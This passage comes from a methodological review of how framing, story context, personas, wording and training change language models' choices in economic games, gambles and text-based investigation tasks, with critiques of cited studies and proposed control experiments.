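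Stating the payoffs as numbers can itself change a model's choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic stories with and without numerical payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (another name for Snowdrift), adding the numbers raised the share of self-interested choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that served the players' combined interest by 10.6 points. When models were given only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, with no story, they defected 91 percent of the time on average. A bare payoff table is therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring a story's effect, since it may prompt a model to respond as if to a textbook exercise in which defecting is the correct answer.

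In some games, it helps to pay attention to surface details as well as payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* also includes a coordination game in which two players win by picking the same option without communicating. Players who considered only the payoffs would have to choose at random and would match half the time. The models matched 85 percent of the time, apparently because some options stand out as obvious choices.

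Rewording the rules can change a model's choices even when the setting stays the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking for this routinely. It compares standard, moralised and risk-focused instructions for one Prisoner's Dilemma, with one model playing and with two models playing each other. It also varies how the models see earlier rounds.

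In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, changing the description of a group vote raised the share of B answers from 4 to 69 percent. Voters who choose A always survive, while voters who choose B die if too few others join them. The first description states that anyone who chooses A will survive. The second states only what happens to B voters if A wins and that everyone survives if B wins, so the reader has to work out that A is always safe. Some models may have missed that A carried no risk, which could be tested by adding the first description's statement about A to the second.

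The effect also varied between model families. Mistral's three models went from choosing B in none of their answers to all of them, while DeepSeek's three went from 25 to 35 percent. About 8 percent of all replies were refusals or otherwise unusable, too few to account for the overall shift.

#### Beliefs that survive a change of story

Sobotka and colleagues studied what language models infer about the other player, which can stay the same even when the models' choices change. They used repeated two-player games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff. They trained simple statistical models, called *probes*, to predict hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy from a language model's internal activity. They then compared the probes' predictions with the language model's answers to direct questions about the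 same facts.

In most cases, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. They became less accurate when the hidden fact took more steps to infer, and the models' beliefs tracked new evidence less well as a game went on. The researchers then turned the repeated games into financial decisions by a chief executive, and The Chameleon into a story about a spy among four analysts. The same patterns appeared, but smaller models became much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy and the secret word, perhaps because the longer stories contained more irrelevant detail.

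This is consistent with the large shifts in cooperation found elsewhere, because the change of story tested the models' beliefs, not how often they cooperated. A model could estimate an opponent's strategy equally well as an executive and as a friend, and still treat the two opponents differently.

### Three investigations with the same rules

Two-option games can show whether a story changes a choice, but not how it affects an agent that must gather information before deciding. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang and colleagues built three text games to study this. In the first, a student traces a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the second, a support engineer diagnoses an IT fault. The third is a detective story set in a Victorian mansion. The paper's abstract calls it a murder mystery, but the case described later is a diamond theft.

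Each game has four stages, in which the agent identifies the category of the problem, names the specific culprit or fault, traces its source or location, and determines the treatment, fix or method. The agent can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between six locations. In each stage, it has a limited number of turns and can use each source only once. Between stages, the researchers clear its memory of everything except its last answer.

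Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played as ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough" or "prefers learning through conversation". Each persona played seven cases per game, three times each, for a total of 1,890 sessions across the three models. The table shows what share of the agents' actions each type made up, as a range across the models. It leaves out moves, which made up the rest.

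| Share of actions | Disease | IT fault | Mansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talking | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Testing | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and tested most in the mansion. For these three actions, the story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. The story also explained more of the variation in the fourth action, moving, except in Llama, where the persona explained slightly more (25 against 21 percent).

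Wang and colleagues call these tendencies *narrative priors*, habits of action that a story brings out regardless of the task's structure. They suggest that models learn these habits from text in which doctors consult, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. The similarity between the three models fits this explanation, but the study did not examine training data, and later training could also have produced the habits.

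#### Whether personas survive a change of story

Personas still strongly affected behaviour within a single story. When Llama played the disease game, its success rate ranged from 0 percent with some personas to 100 percent with others. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas from behaviour was right about 32 percent of the time when trained and tested on the same story, compared with 10 percent by chance. When it was trained on one story and tested on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4 percent.

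That figure probably exaggerates how much of the persona disappears. When trained on the IT game and tested on the disease game, the classifier labelled 97 percent of sessions as the sociable persona. Agents rarely talk in the IT game, so almost anyone in the disease game looks talkative by comparison. A fairer test would first subtract each story's average behaviour, as the researchers did for their profile correlations. In those correlations, the sociable persona scored 0.80 in Llama, so its agents behaved distinctively in all three stories. It scored only 0.22 in GPT-4o, where no persona exceeded 0.33, a score that shuffled labels reached 5 percent of the time.

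The researchers also report that keeping only the five most consistent personas raised accuracy across stories to 21 percent. They compare this with a chance level of 10 percent, which is right only if the classifier was still choosing among all ten personas. If it was choosing among five, the chance level would be 20 percent.

#### Links with task success

Following the story is a good strategy if it leads agents to use the most informative sources. The researchers tested this by measuring how the action each story encouraged correlated with success in the task.

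| Action encouraged by the story | Llama | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the IT game | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.34 |
| Talking in the disease game | +0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Testing in the mansion | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

Four of the nine correlations between these habits and performance are significantly positive, three are significantly negative, and the other two (−0.13 and +0.04) could be due to chance. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the habits hurt performance more often than not. A negative correlation also doesn't show that talking or testing caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck might do more of both.

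The agents also had little chance to learn which sources were useful, because each session started afresh and they retained almost nothing between stages. With no other information about a case, an investigator might sensibly start with the patients in an outbreak and the logs in an IT fault. To show that a model keeps choosing the sources a story suggests even when they aren't useful, a test would have to give it a chance to learn which sources are.

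#### Whether the games really match

The disease game has 7 characters and 12 documents, the IT game has 5 and 12, and the mansion game has 7 and 15. These differences are too small to explain the results. An agent choosing at random among characters and documents would talk 37 percent of the time in the disease game and 29 percent in the IT game, or about 1.3 times as often. The real agents talked nearly five times as often in the disease game as in the IT game. They also read more than twice as often in the IT game, although both games have 12 documents.

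A more serious concern is that the sources may not be equally useful across the games. In the IT game, reading was correlated with success for every model, possibly because its documents hold more of the answer. If so, the actions have different values in the three games, and reading more in one of them is a response to that game's structure. The paper describes the sources as functionally equivalent, but equal access doesn't guarantee equally useful information. The actions also differ in meaning, since a "test" checks an object for disease in one game and a suspect's alibi in another.

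Running an agent that picks at random from the menu in all three games would show how much the menus favour each action. The researchers could also put the same clue in the same type of source in every game, so that if a character reveals it in the disease game, a character also reveals it in the IT game. Without such checks, the games share rules and a sequence of steps but don't meet the definition of matched choices.

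### Changing the personas, the labels and the story

Wang and colleagues ran further experiments with GPT-4o to find out what makes behaviour carry over from one story to another. They proposed that a persona's behaviour carries over when the persona has *behavioural anchors*, which are features that differ from the average in the same direction in all three stories. The number of anchors explained 65 percent of the variation in the profile correlations. This result is partly circular, because a persona that differs from the average in the same way in every story will have a high profile correlation almost by definition.

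Rewriting a persona is a better test. The original sociable persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The rewritten version "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", with no word that names an action. Its profile correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.01, which the paper reports as a 95 percent drop. But even the original score was within the range that shuffled labels often produce, so there was little consistency to lose. The change in talking is stronger evidence. The original talked more than other personas in all three stories, and the rewritten version lost more than half of that lead in each.

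The rewrite is also much harder to understand. Testing "Enjoys working with others," which leaves out the action words without adding jargon, would show whether concrete or plain wording made the difference.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a persona that covers every source once, its correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37. But elsewhere the paper lists a correlation of about zero for the same persona in GPT-4o, so this result needs checking. The number of action words in each of the ten descriptions did not significantly predict which personas carried over. The paper's advice to describe personas through concrete actions is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 95 percent figure suggests.

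#### Direct orders and coded actions

Telling an agent what to do worked better than giving it a personality, but it didn't remove the effect of the story. GPT-4o received orders to devote at least 60 percent of its actions to one type: reading, talking or testing. The requested action became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and story, but its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories, compared with 13 to 33 points without orders.

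The order to test more had no effect in the mansion. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the story had already raised testing as high as it could go. But GPT-4o normally spent only about 19 percent of its actions there on tests, far below the 60 percent it was told to reach. Either it didn't follow the order or it ran out of things to test. If it ran out, the games also differ in the number of available tests, which the published counts leave out.

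Another experiment replaced the action verbs with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" for reading. If the words "read" and "talk" had caused the differences between stories, those differences should have shrunk. But talking in the disease game rose from 31 to 52 percent of actions, and reading in the IT game stayed close to its usual level. Testing in the mansion rose from 18 to 32 percent, though with only seven sessions per story that increase could be chance. So the verbs alone probably didn't cause the differences. The names of the characters and documents could still have guided the model, since the researchers describe replacing only the verbs.

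#### A fourth story

Finally, the researchers wrote a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, and registered in advance their prediction that GPT-4o would talk more in it than its average across the first three. It did, with talking making up 21.3 percent of its actions, compared with an average of 17.7 percent. But the IT game's 6.2 percent lowers that average considerably, and the kitchen game was only slightly above the mansion game's 18.3 percent. A single prediction of "above average" could also easily come true by luck. Predicting how several new games would rank by amount of talking would be a much harder test.

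Adding the kitchen story to the other three hardly changed the ranking of personas by consistency, with a correlation of 0.95 between the old and new rankings. Much of that agreement arises because the old score makes up half of the new one. Four stories make six pairs, and three of those are the original pairs.

### Newer models

The investigation study used models released in 2024 and 2025, and a search found no replication with newer ones. In gambles, stories affected the choices of the newest GPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek models much less than those of earlier versions. That may not carry over to investigations, where a model can't choose just by comparing two averages. But a newer model may plan its search more carefully and rely less on what doctors or detectives usually do. Repeating the original design with one new model would take 630 sessions.

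## Finding out why the choices differ

A model can value the same gamble differently in two stories for many reasons. The invented model that values Dana's gamble at $42.50 in the shop and $32.50 at the broker might have learned from advice about prudent investing, allowed for the chance that the broker wouldn't pay, or treated "rebate" as a smaller loss instead of a gain. A tester can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring both certainty equivalents (CEs) again.

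### Tests for seven causes

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Nothing; run both stories again | The gap shrinks to the size of its random error |
| Option position | Use the same order in both stories, then reverse it in both | The gap disappears once the orders match |
| Failed arithmetic | Ask for the gamble's average in a separate conversation | The model gets it wrong in one story only |
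| Missing facts | State Dana's savings, her goal and a guarantee of payment in both stories | The gap closes |
| Domain vocabulary | Swap or remove the domain words and keep the numbers | The gap follows the words |
| Consequences or duties | Give both stories the same duty, or neither | The gap follows the duty, whatever the words |
| Refusal | Count refusals in each story, then reword the story that causes more | The refusal rate changes although the payoffs don't |

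A second run matters most when the tester noticed the gap because it was the largest of several. With the earlier standard error of $1.18, the largest of ten gaps would typically be a little over $2 even for a perfectly consistent model, but the gap for that pair would average zero on a rerun. The other tests need a control, because any edit to a prompt can move the CE slightly. The tester can estimate the effect of editing alone by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about opening hours.

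If the model correctly gives the average as $50 for both stories when asked separately from the choice, bad arithmetic probably isn't the cause. Asking for the average just before the choice is a worse test, because it hints that the choice should depend on the average. When Huang and Chen did this with a game that models could play 100 times on a budget of $10,000, the number of models that bid up to the limit of $100 per game rose from 15 to 22 out of 28. All 28 had already shown they could calculate an expected value, so the request probably changed how much they relied on the calculation.

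To test whether missing facts explain the difference, the tester can add "Dana has $30,000 in savings" or "A bank guarantees both payments" to both stories. These sentences leave either choice open, so if adding one makes the model choose the same way in both stories, it had probably been assuming something different in each.

Stating a goal is a stronger intervention. If Dana wants the most money on average, her CE should be $50 in both stories. If she needs at least $40 tomorrow to pay a bill, she should take any sure amount of $40 or more and gamble if offered less. Mikaelson and colleagues found that in some vignettes, such as the one about farming, adding "your goal is to maximize X" caused most of the instability. This suggests the models had been using a different goal when none was stated. But an explicit goal can also override a habit that has nothing to do with missing facts, so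 if the gap closes after adding one, that is weaker evidence of what caused it.

#### Swapping the vocabulary

Swapping words between the stories shows how much of the gap comes from vocabulary. The tester writes a shop that offers "gains" and a broker that offers "rebates", and then measures all four combinations on a ladder with $1 steps. The invented model might give these CEs:

| | "Rebate" | "Gain" |
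|---|---|---|
| Shop | $42.50 | $35.50 |
| Broker | $39.50 | $32.50 |

Changing the word lowers the certainty equivalent by $7 in either setting, and changing the setting lowers it by $3 with either word, so the word accounts for $7 of the $10 gap. The tester can also remove the domain by having "a company" offer Dana "two payments". The investigation study did something similar when it rewrote a sociable persona without its action words.

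A tester needs all four combinations of word and setting to see whether the two affect each other. Mikaelson and colleagues compared models choosing tokens for themselves with models choosing tokens worth money for a person. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, changing the recipient from the model to a person lowered the CE by 0.39 tokens, and then attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06. Two successive steps always add up to the total, so such sums can't reveal an interaction, though the researchers conclude from them that there is no evidence of one. Testing for an interaction requires the missing fourth case, where the model's own tokens are worth money.

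#### Duties and refusals

The same method can test whether a duty affects the model's choices. Neither of Dana's stories mentions one, so the tester can make the model her licensed adviser in the broker story, the shop story, and then both. If the model is more cautious wherever it has this role, it is responding to the duty and not to the word "broker". The pension vignette would need several such tests, for example shortening the horizon from ten years to one, or having the manager invest their own savings.

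Refusals need a separate explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 refused least often when choosing for another AI, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that neither the size nor the spread of a gamble explained the model's refusals. If a story causes refusals, the tester should reword it until the model answers in nearly every run before comparing CEs.

### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

Asking the model why it made a choice would be quicker, but its answer is weak evidence. In the pension vignette, Claude Opus 5 weighed the gamble's higher average against similar concerns whether it ended up choosing the gamble or the sure return. Because it gave similar reasons for both choices, those reasons can't explain why it made one rather than the other. The written reasons may also differ from whatever produced the choice, as with the coded replies in the same study.

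Asking for reasons can change the choice. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models the same gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. The request affected every model's choices to some extent, and conversational models were affected the most. Models were typically closest to the expected value when they gave a one-sentence explanation. A tester who asks for reasons may therefore get an explanation of a different choice from the one under study.

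Stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test. A tester can remove the considerations Opus 5 mentioned, such as compounding or the manager's duty, from the pension vignette one at a time and see whether the choice changes. If no single removal changes it, the reasons may still matter, because the remaining ones could be enough to produce the same choice. The tester should then remove all of them and restore them one at a time.

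### Gain and loss wording

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* removed a difference in models' choices with a single change, though the result is only weak evidence about the cause. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance of no positive financial outcome. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

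The two versions led to different recommendations in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons. The rate ranged from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Models switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 percent of comparisons, and 98.1 percent of the changes involved "uncertain". In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, the answer went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. A tester who discarded the uncertain answers would have missed nearly all of the effect.

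The researchers then studied three of the models on 32 scenarios. Repeating an identical prompt changed the answer in 7.1 percent of comparisons, even at a temperature of 0. Rewording the prompt changed it in about 34 percent. When every prompt stated both probabilities, the rate for reworded prompts fell to 6.7 percent. Telling the models to rely on the underlying probabilities instead of the wording lowered that rate only to 22.8 percent.

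The fall to 6.7 percent was almost inevitable. Both versions now contained the same sentence, which gave the probability of success and then the probability of failure. The prompts were therefore identical, and the models' answers could differ only through random variation. The rewording is a practical fix, because an advice system could rewrite its users' questions in the same way. But the result doesn't show that a model given both probabilities will ignore the wording. A better test would state both probabilities in both versions, but put success first in one and failure first in the other.

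Missing facts could also explain part of the original effect. The startup question doesn't include how much the investor could gain or lose, so the wording may have influenced the amounts the models assumed. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a model could reasonably treat that as a hint about what the person wants. Stating the payoffs and the person's goal in both versions would test these explanations.

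### More information before choosing

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether giving models more facts reduces the effect of wording. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. In the loss version, 400 people will die for certain under the safe programme. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of 0, 2, 3 or 4 cards.

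The six models made 11,519 usable choices across four scenarios, including paraphrases and versions with the opposite wording. The table excludes the paraphrases and shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
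| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with two cards than with none in every model, but a change in format may explain part of the drop. Models answered immediately when there were no cards, but when there were cards they first chose which ones to open and then answered in a second turn. Most of the cards' details also count against the gamble, which could make a model choose the safe option more often without making it any less sensitive to wording.

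For example, suppose loss wording always lowers the log-odds of a safe choice by 3. A model that chooses the safe option 95 percent of the time under gain wording will then choose it 49 percent of the time under loss wording. If the cards raise the log-odds by 3 under both wordings, the model will choose the safe option 99.7 percent of the time under gain wording and 95 percent under loss wording. The gap falls from 46 points to 5, even though loss wording still lowers the log-odds by 3.

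Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this pattern. Its gap fell from 27 to 7 points, but the estimated effect of loss wording on its log-odds was about −2.1 both without cards and with up to four. A better experiment would use cards that favour neither option and include a control condition in which the models open cards that only repeat what they already know.

The gap also depended on the exact wording. Without cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points between the original text and its paraphrases, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap remaining with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, which resembles a famous problem from 1981. The study also included 198 students. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. However, the gain scenarios always came first and covered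 different topics, so the wording may not be the reason.

Loss wording made models more likely to advise against a risky step in the advice study, but more likely to gamble here. This is probably because the loss words in the startup question describe only the failure of the risky action, while in the outbreak question they also describe the safe option as 400 certain deaths. Testers therefore can't assume that loss wording makes a model more willing to take risks.

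### A cautious answer without a coherent rule

Huang and Chen used the St. Petersburg game, the coin-tossing puzzle with an infinite average prize, to test whether cautious answers come from a coherent rule. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models still offered a finite amount to play, and the median offer was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if none landed heads. The average prize becomes

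20 × $1 + (1 / 2²⁰) × $2²⁰ = $21

They counted 26 models as following the mathematics in this version. These models typically bid exactly $21, though the category also includes infinite or impossible bids.

Bidding $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one is a mistake whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, because the full game pays just as much if heads comes up within 20 tosses and more if it doesn't. The published counts imply that at least 12 models made this mistake, since at least 14 bid $10 or less for the full game and only two were not counted as bidding $21 or more for the shortened one.

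This could be because the models recall the usual small answer to the famous puzzle, but Huang and Chen's tests show only that the models' answers are inconsistent, not why. All 28 models had passed the calculation check, so calculation is probably less common among language models in general than among these.

Other changes suggested that few of the models reasoned as a cautious person would. At the same temperature, 22 models did not consistently bid more as the player's job changed from produce sorter to nurse to IT manager, although a job title is a fairly weak reason to do so. Adding "Imagine you are a human" at a temperature of 0 raised the number of humanlike patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 stayed in the same non-humanlike category.

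### Three readings and what they predict

A model's choices could reflect a stable attitude to risk, a fixed calculation such as always picking the option with the higher average outcome, or a response to surface cues such as the word "broker". These explanations can fit the same result but predict different responses to new matched choices.

| New test | Lasting disposition | Fixed calculation | Surface cues |
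|---|---|---|---|
| The same gamble as compensation from an airline | About as cautious as in other domains | CE of $50 | CE depends on the airline's wording |
| A 25 percent chance of $200 in both stories | CE falls by a similar amount in both | CE stays at $50 | A gap between the stories remains |
| "Rebate" and "gain" swapped | No change | No change | CEs move with the words |
| The odds shown as a list of past outcomes | Similar caution, with some error in judging the odds | Close to the list's average | CE may change a lot |

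Changing the odds is particularly useful because it can show whether a model is being cautious or following a simple rule. Suppose a model values Dana's original gamble at $37.50. If it has the power utility described earlier, it should value a 25 percent chance of $200 at about $28, because this gamble is riskier but has the same average payoff. If it just takes three quarters of the average payoff, it will still answer $37.50.

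There is some evidence for each reading. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* found similar rankings in drone flights, triage and investing. This favours a disposition, because a single calculation would not easily produce similar rankings in all three. Ge and colleagues' results support the view that reasoning models calculate. Across the gambles in their study, the choices of the leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 or more with those of an expected-value maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for leading conversational models.

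Ge and colleagues also ran a version of the last test in the table, replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 simulated past outcomes. This changed conversational models' choices considerably and reasoning models' choices modestly, which suggests that conversational models depend more on how a gamble is presented. But a model can also combine these ways of choosing, for example by calculating when given bare numbers and following familiar advice when the question is about a pension fund.

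### Whether attitudes should differ between domains

Predictability is the main argument for using the same attitude everywhere. A fund manager might test a model with a small sum and then trust it with the whole portfolio. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that if the model becomes much more cautious with the larger sum, the manager could miss out on millions of dollars. Buchanan and Foster also warn that preferences measured with portfolios may not describe a model's behaviour elsewhere.

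Differences between domains can also cost the user money. The invented model would give up a sure $42 for a gamble offered by a shop, then trade the same gamble to a broker for a sure $33. A seller who could choose the wording would gain $9 from Dana each time. It would also be unfair to give two people with the same needs different advice because one mentions the chance of success and the other the chance of failure.

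The opposing argument is that an agent should serve its user's aims. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán consider how developers could calibrate agents to their users' attitudes to risk. People's attitudes often differ between domains, so an agent that copied its user would be inconsistent too. Some roles also require more care than others. A model that took the same risks with a pension fund as with a series of $100 bets would be predictable, but it could neglect its duty to the pensioners.

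Whether an agent should copy a difference in its user's attitudes depends on what causes the difference. If Dana invests cautiously because she will need the money in retirement, her caution is part of her aims. If she is only reacting to the word "gain", copying her would expose her to the $9 loss. The evidence about an individual user is rarely good enough to settle this. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people's behaviour and general self-reports are better evidence than their choices between lotteries, but that even the best data will be fairly coarse. They suggest that matching users to preset risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude. Coarse data might justify more caution with a pension than with a purchase, but would hardly justify a $10 difference between two one-day cash offers.

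Swapping the words and duties between versions of a decision can help settle whether a particular difference in the model's choices is justified. The difference is easier to defend if it still depends on the duty after the wording changes, and hard to defend if changing the wording alone produces it. If the user's aims are unknown, the model has good reason to ask about them or answer "uncertain", but it should do so under both wordings.

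A model can be predictable without being equally cautious everywhere. If it is always more careful by a known amount when acting as a licensed adviser, a developer can predict its choices as well as those of a model whose caution never changes.

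## Whether a trained risk attitude carries over to other domains

A model that is equally cautious in two domains may have one risk attitude, or two separate ones that happen to match. Researchers can try to tell which by changing the model's risk attitude in one domain and measuring whether its choices change in the other. If training a model to take more risks with money also leads it to take more risks with health or recreation, its choices in those domains have a partly shared cause. If only its choices about money change, the training probably taught it something specific to that task.

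Whether or not a trained risk attitude carries over to other domains, the result is not conclusive on its own. A model that gives a bolder answer to a health question after training in another domain could have just learned to pick larger numbers. If the training doesn't carry over, that shows only that the trained behaviour is specific to its domain. The model's original risk attitude could still be general, just as a person can learn a bold blackjack strategy without changing how they drive.

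Researchers have three main ways to change a model's attitude:

- An *instruction* in the prompt tells the model to be cautious or bold, or shows it examples to follow. The model itself stays the same, and the effect ends with the prompt.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further and changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so the effect lasts.
- *Steering* adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a *direction*, to the model's internal activity while it answers. Researchers can apply exactly the same push during a questionnaire and a gamble.

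### Training a model to a chosen level of risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on portfolio choices to give it a chosen value of β, their measure of risk aversion. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with that β would favour one over the other. They then trained the model to bring its preference between the letters A and B close to that figure, and estimated β again from pairs not used in training.

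The last column below gives, for each measured β, the extra return the model would need to accept a standard deviation of 30 percent instead of 10 percent, starting from a return of 5 percent.

| Version of the model | Target β | Measured β | Extra return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.0091 | 8.8 points |
| Higher target | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 3.9 points |
| Lower target | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.07 points |

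The fine-tuned models missed their targets by about 1 percent and 13 percent. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but by their printed standard errors, both are more than three standard errors away. The misses are still too small to matter in practice.

Both targets are less risk-averse than the untuned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether training can make a model more cautious. The lower target may not have required any attitude to risk. The test portfolios have returns in whole percentages, and at a β of 0.0001 even the largest difference in risk is worth less than a third of a point of return, so a model that always picked the higher return would nearly always make the right choice. The fine-tuned models also lost almost all of the untuned model's bias towards one letter, but the training penalised that bias directly.

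Every test used the portfolio format. Buchanan and Foster didn't repeat their rewording check on the fine-tuned models, although rewording had moved the untuned model's β by twice the distance between the two targets. The trained risk attitude might therefore not hold when the prompt is reworded, let alone in another domain.

### From two-option lotteries to other tests

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested their trained models further from the training task. They trained six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on choices between two money lotteries. Three of their six targets used power utility, with the risk-aversion parameter *r* set to 1, 0.71 or −5. Choosers with these values would like an even chance of $100 or $200 as much as a certain $141, $144 or $179 respectively (all approximate). The two risk-averse targets are almost the same, and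 the risk-seeking one is extreme.

The more successful training method was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. On new two-option lotteries, the trained models' choices matched the target's 91 percent of the time on average. On lotteries with four options, the average was 80 percent, ranging from 71 to 94. A perfect copy of the target would have scored between 84 and almost 100 percent on these four-option lotteries, because the target's choices are somewhat random.

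Wang and colleagues compare the four-option scores with the 25 percent expected from guessing, which is too low a baseline. An even chance of $600 or $800 is better than an even chance of $100 or $300 under every target, so an untrained model would probably choose it too. The published four-option scores cover only trained models, so they don't show how much of the 80 percent came from the training. The new lotteries also kept the same currency and style of wording, so they test a new format within one domain.

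#### Questionnaires after training

Wang and colleagues used the DOSPERT questionnaire to test whether the trained risk attitude carried over outside finance. They gave its 30 items, each rated from 1 to 7, to Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on the three power-utility targets. The version trained to be risk-seeking gave the highest ratings for financial risk-taking. The versions differed less in their answers about ethical, health, recreational and social risks. The results were published as charts without numerical values, so the size of the carry-over is unclear. Half of the financial items are about betting a day's income, which is close to the lotteries used in training, so the change was largest where the test most resembled the training.

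The risk-seeking version also rated the activities as less risky. A habit of giving high numbers can't explain this result, because it would have raised both sets of ratings. But training may have changed not only how willing the model is to accept a given danger, but also how dangerous it says an activity is. Weber and colleagues measured these separately in people.

The researchers also used Grable and Lytton's 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, in which higher scores mean more tolerance. The models trained with an *r* of −5 scored 4 to 6 points higher than those trained with an *r* of 1. Telling the untrained models to act as an aggressive or a cautious investor had a larger effect, with a gap of 8 to 29 points between the two roles, depending on the model. But showing two of the models up to 40 examples of a target's lottery choices did not help them predict the target's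 next choice.

An instruction to answer as a "young, aggressive trader" almost determines the answers to a survey about investing, so its larger effect there is little evidence of how it would affect other decisions. The survey also has a weakness as a measure of risk attitude. One question offers a sure $1,000, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. The riskiest option also has the highest expected value, at $5,000, so a model that only maximises expected value gets the top score for risk tolerance.

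Instructions can also work less well in harder tasks. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether models take the risks that would suit a described person. The models made reasonable decisions in simple, personalised situations but did worse in more complex economic tasks. Training with DPO improved their loss-related behaviour. The study varies the decision's complexity more than its domain, but it gives testers reason to check an instructed attitude in the kind of task the model will do.

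### Steering what a model reports and what it chooses

A model's questionnaire answers can change while its choices stay the same. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both under the same steering in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured choices with two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which going further can earn more but risks a loss. They measured self-reports with the DOSPERT risk-taking questionnaire and a general personality questionnaire.

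Researchers typically build a direction by recording a model's internal activity under two contrasting conditions and subtracting one average from the other. Kocielnik and colleagues used four sources of contrast: instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game, the model's own choices in that game, descriptions of risk-taking people, and personality profiles that never mention risk. They compared each direction's effect with the effects of random directions. In the table, one unit is one standard deviation of the random effects, and the researchers counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 units from the random average.

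| Source of the direction | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on personality |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering directions derived from descriptions and personality profiles changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed the choices in none of 40, even when the steering was stronger. This kind of steering makes a model's questionnaire answers more risk-seeking without making its choices riskier. Researchers using only questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that it had made the models bolder.

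Directions built from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but a direction from one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other (95 percent interval: 3 to 13 percent). Both games test how much risk a player will take for a reward, so a general attitude to risk should have affected behaviour in both.

The direction may not have carried over to the balloon game because it never represented an attitude to risk. The researchers built it by comparing situations where the model would go far with ones where it would stop early. If the model goes further when the game is safer, the direction could represent the safety of the board instead of a taste for risk. That would make the model turn over more cards without affecting its choices in the balloon game. Comparing a cautious and a bold version of the model on identical boards would remove this problem.

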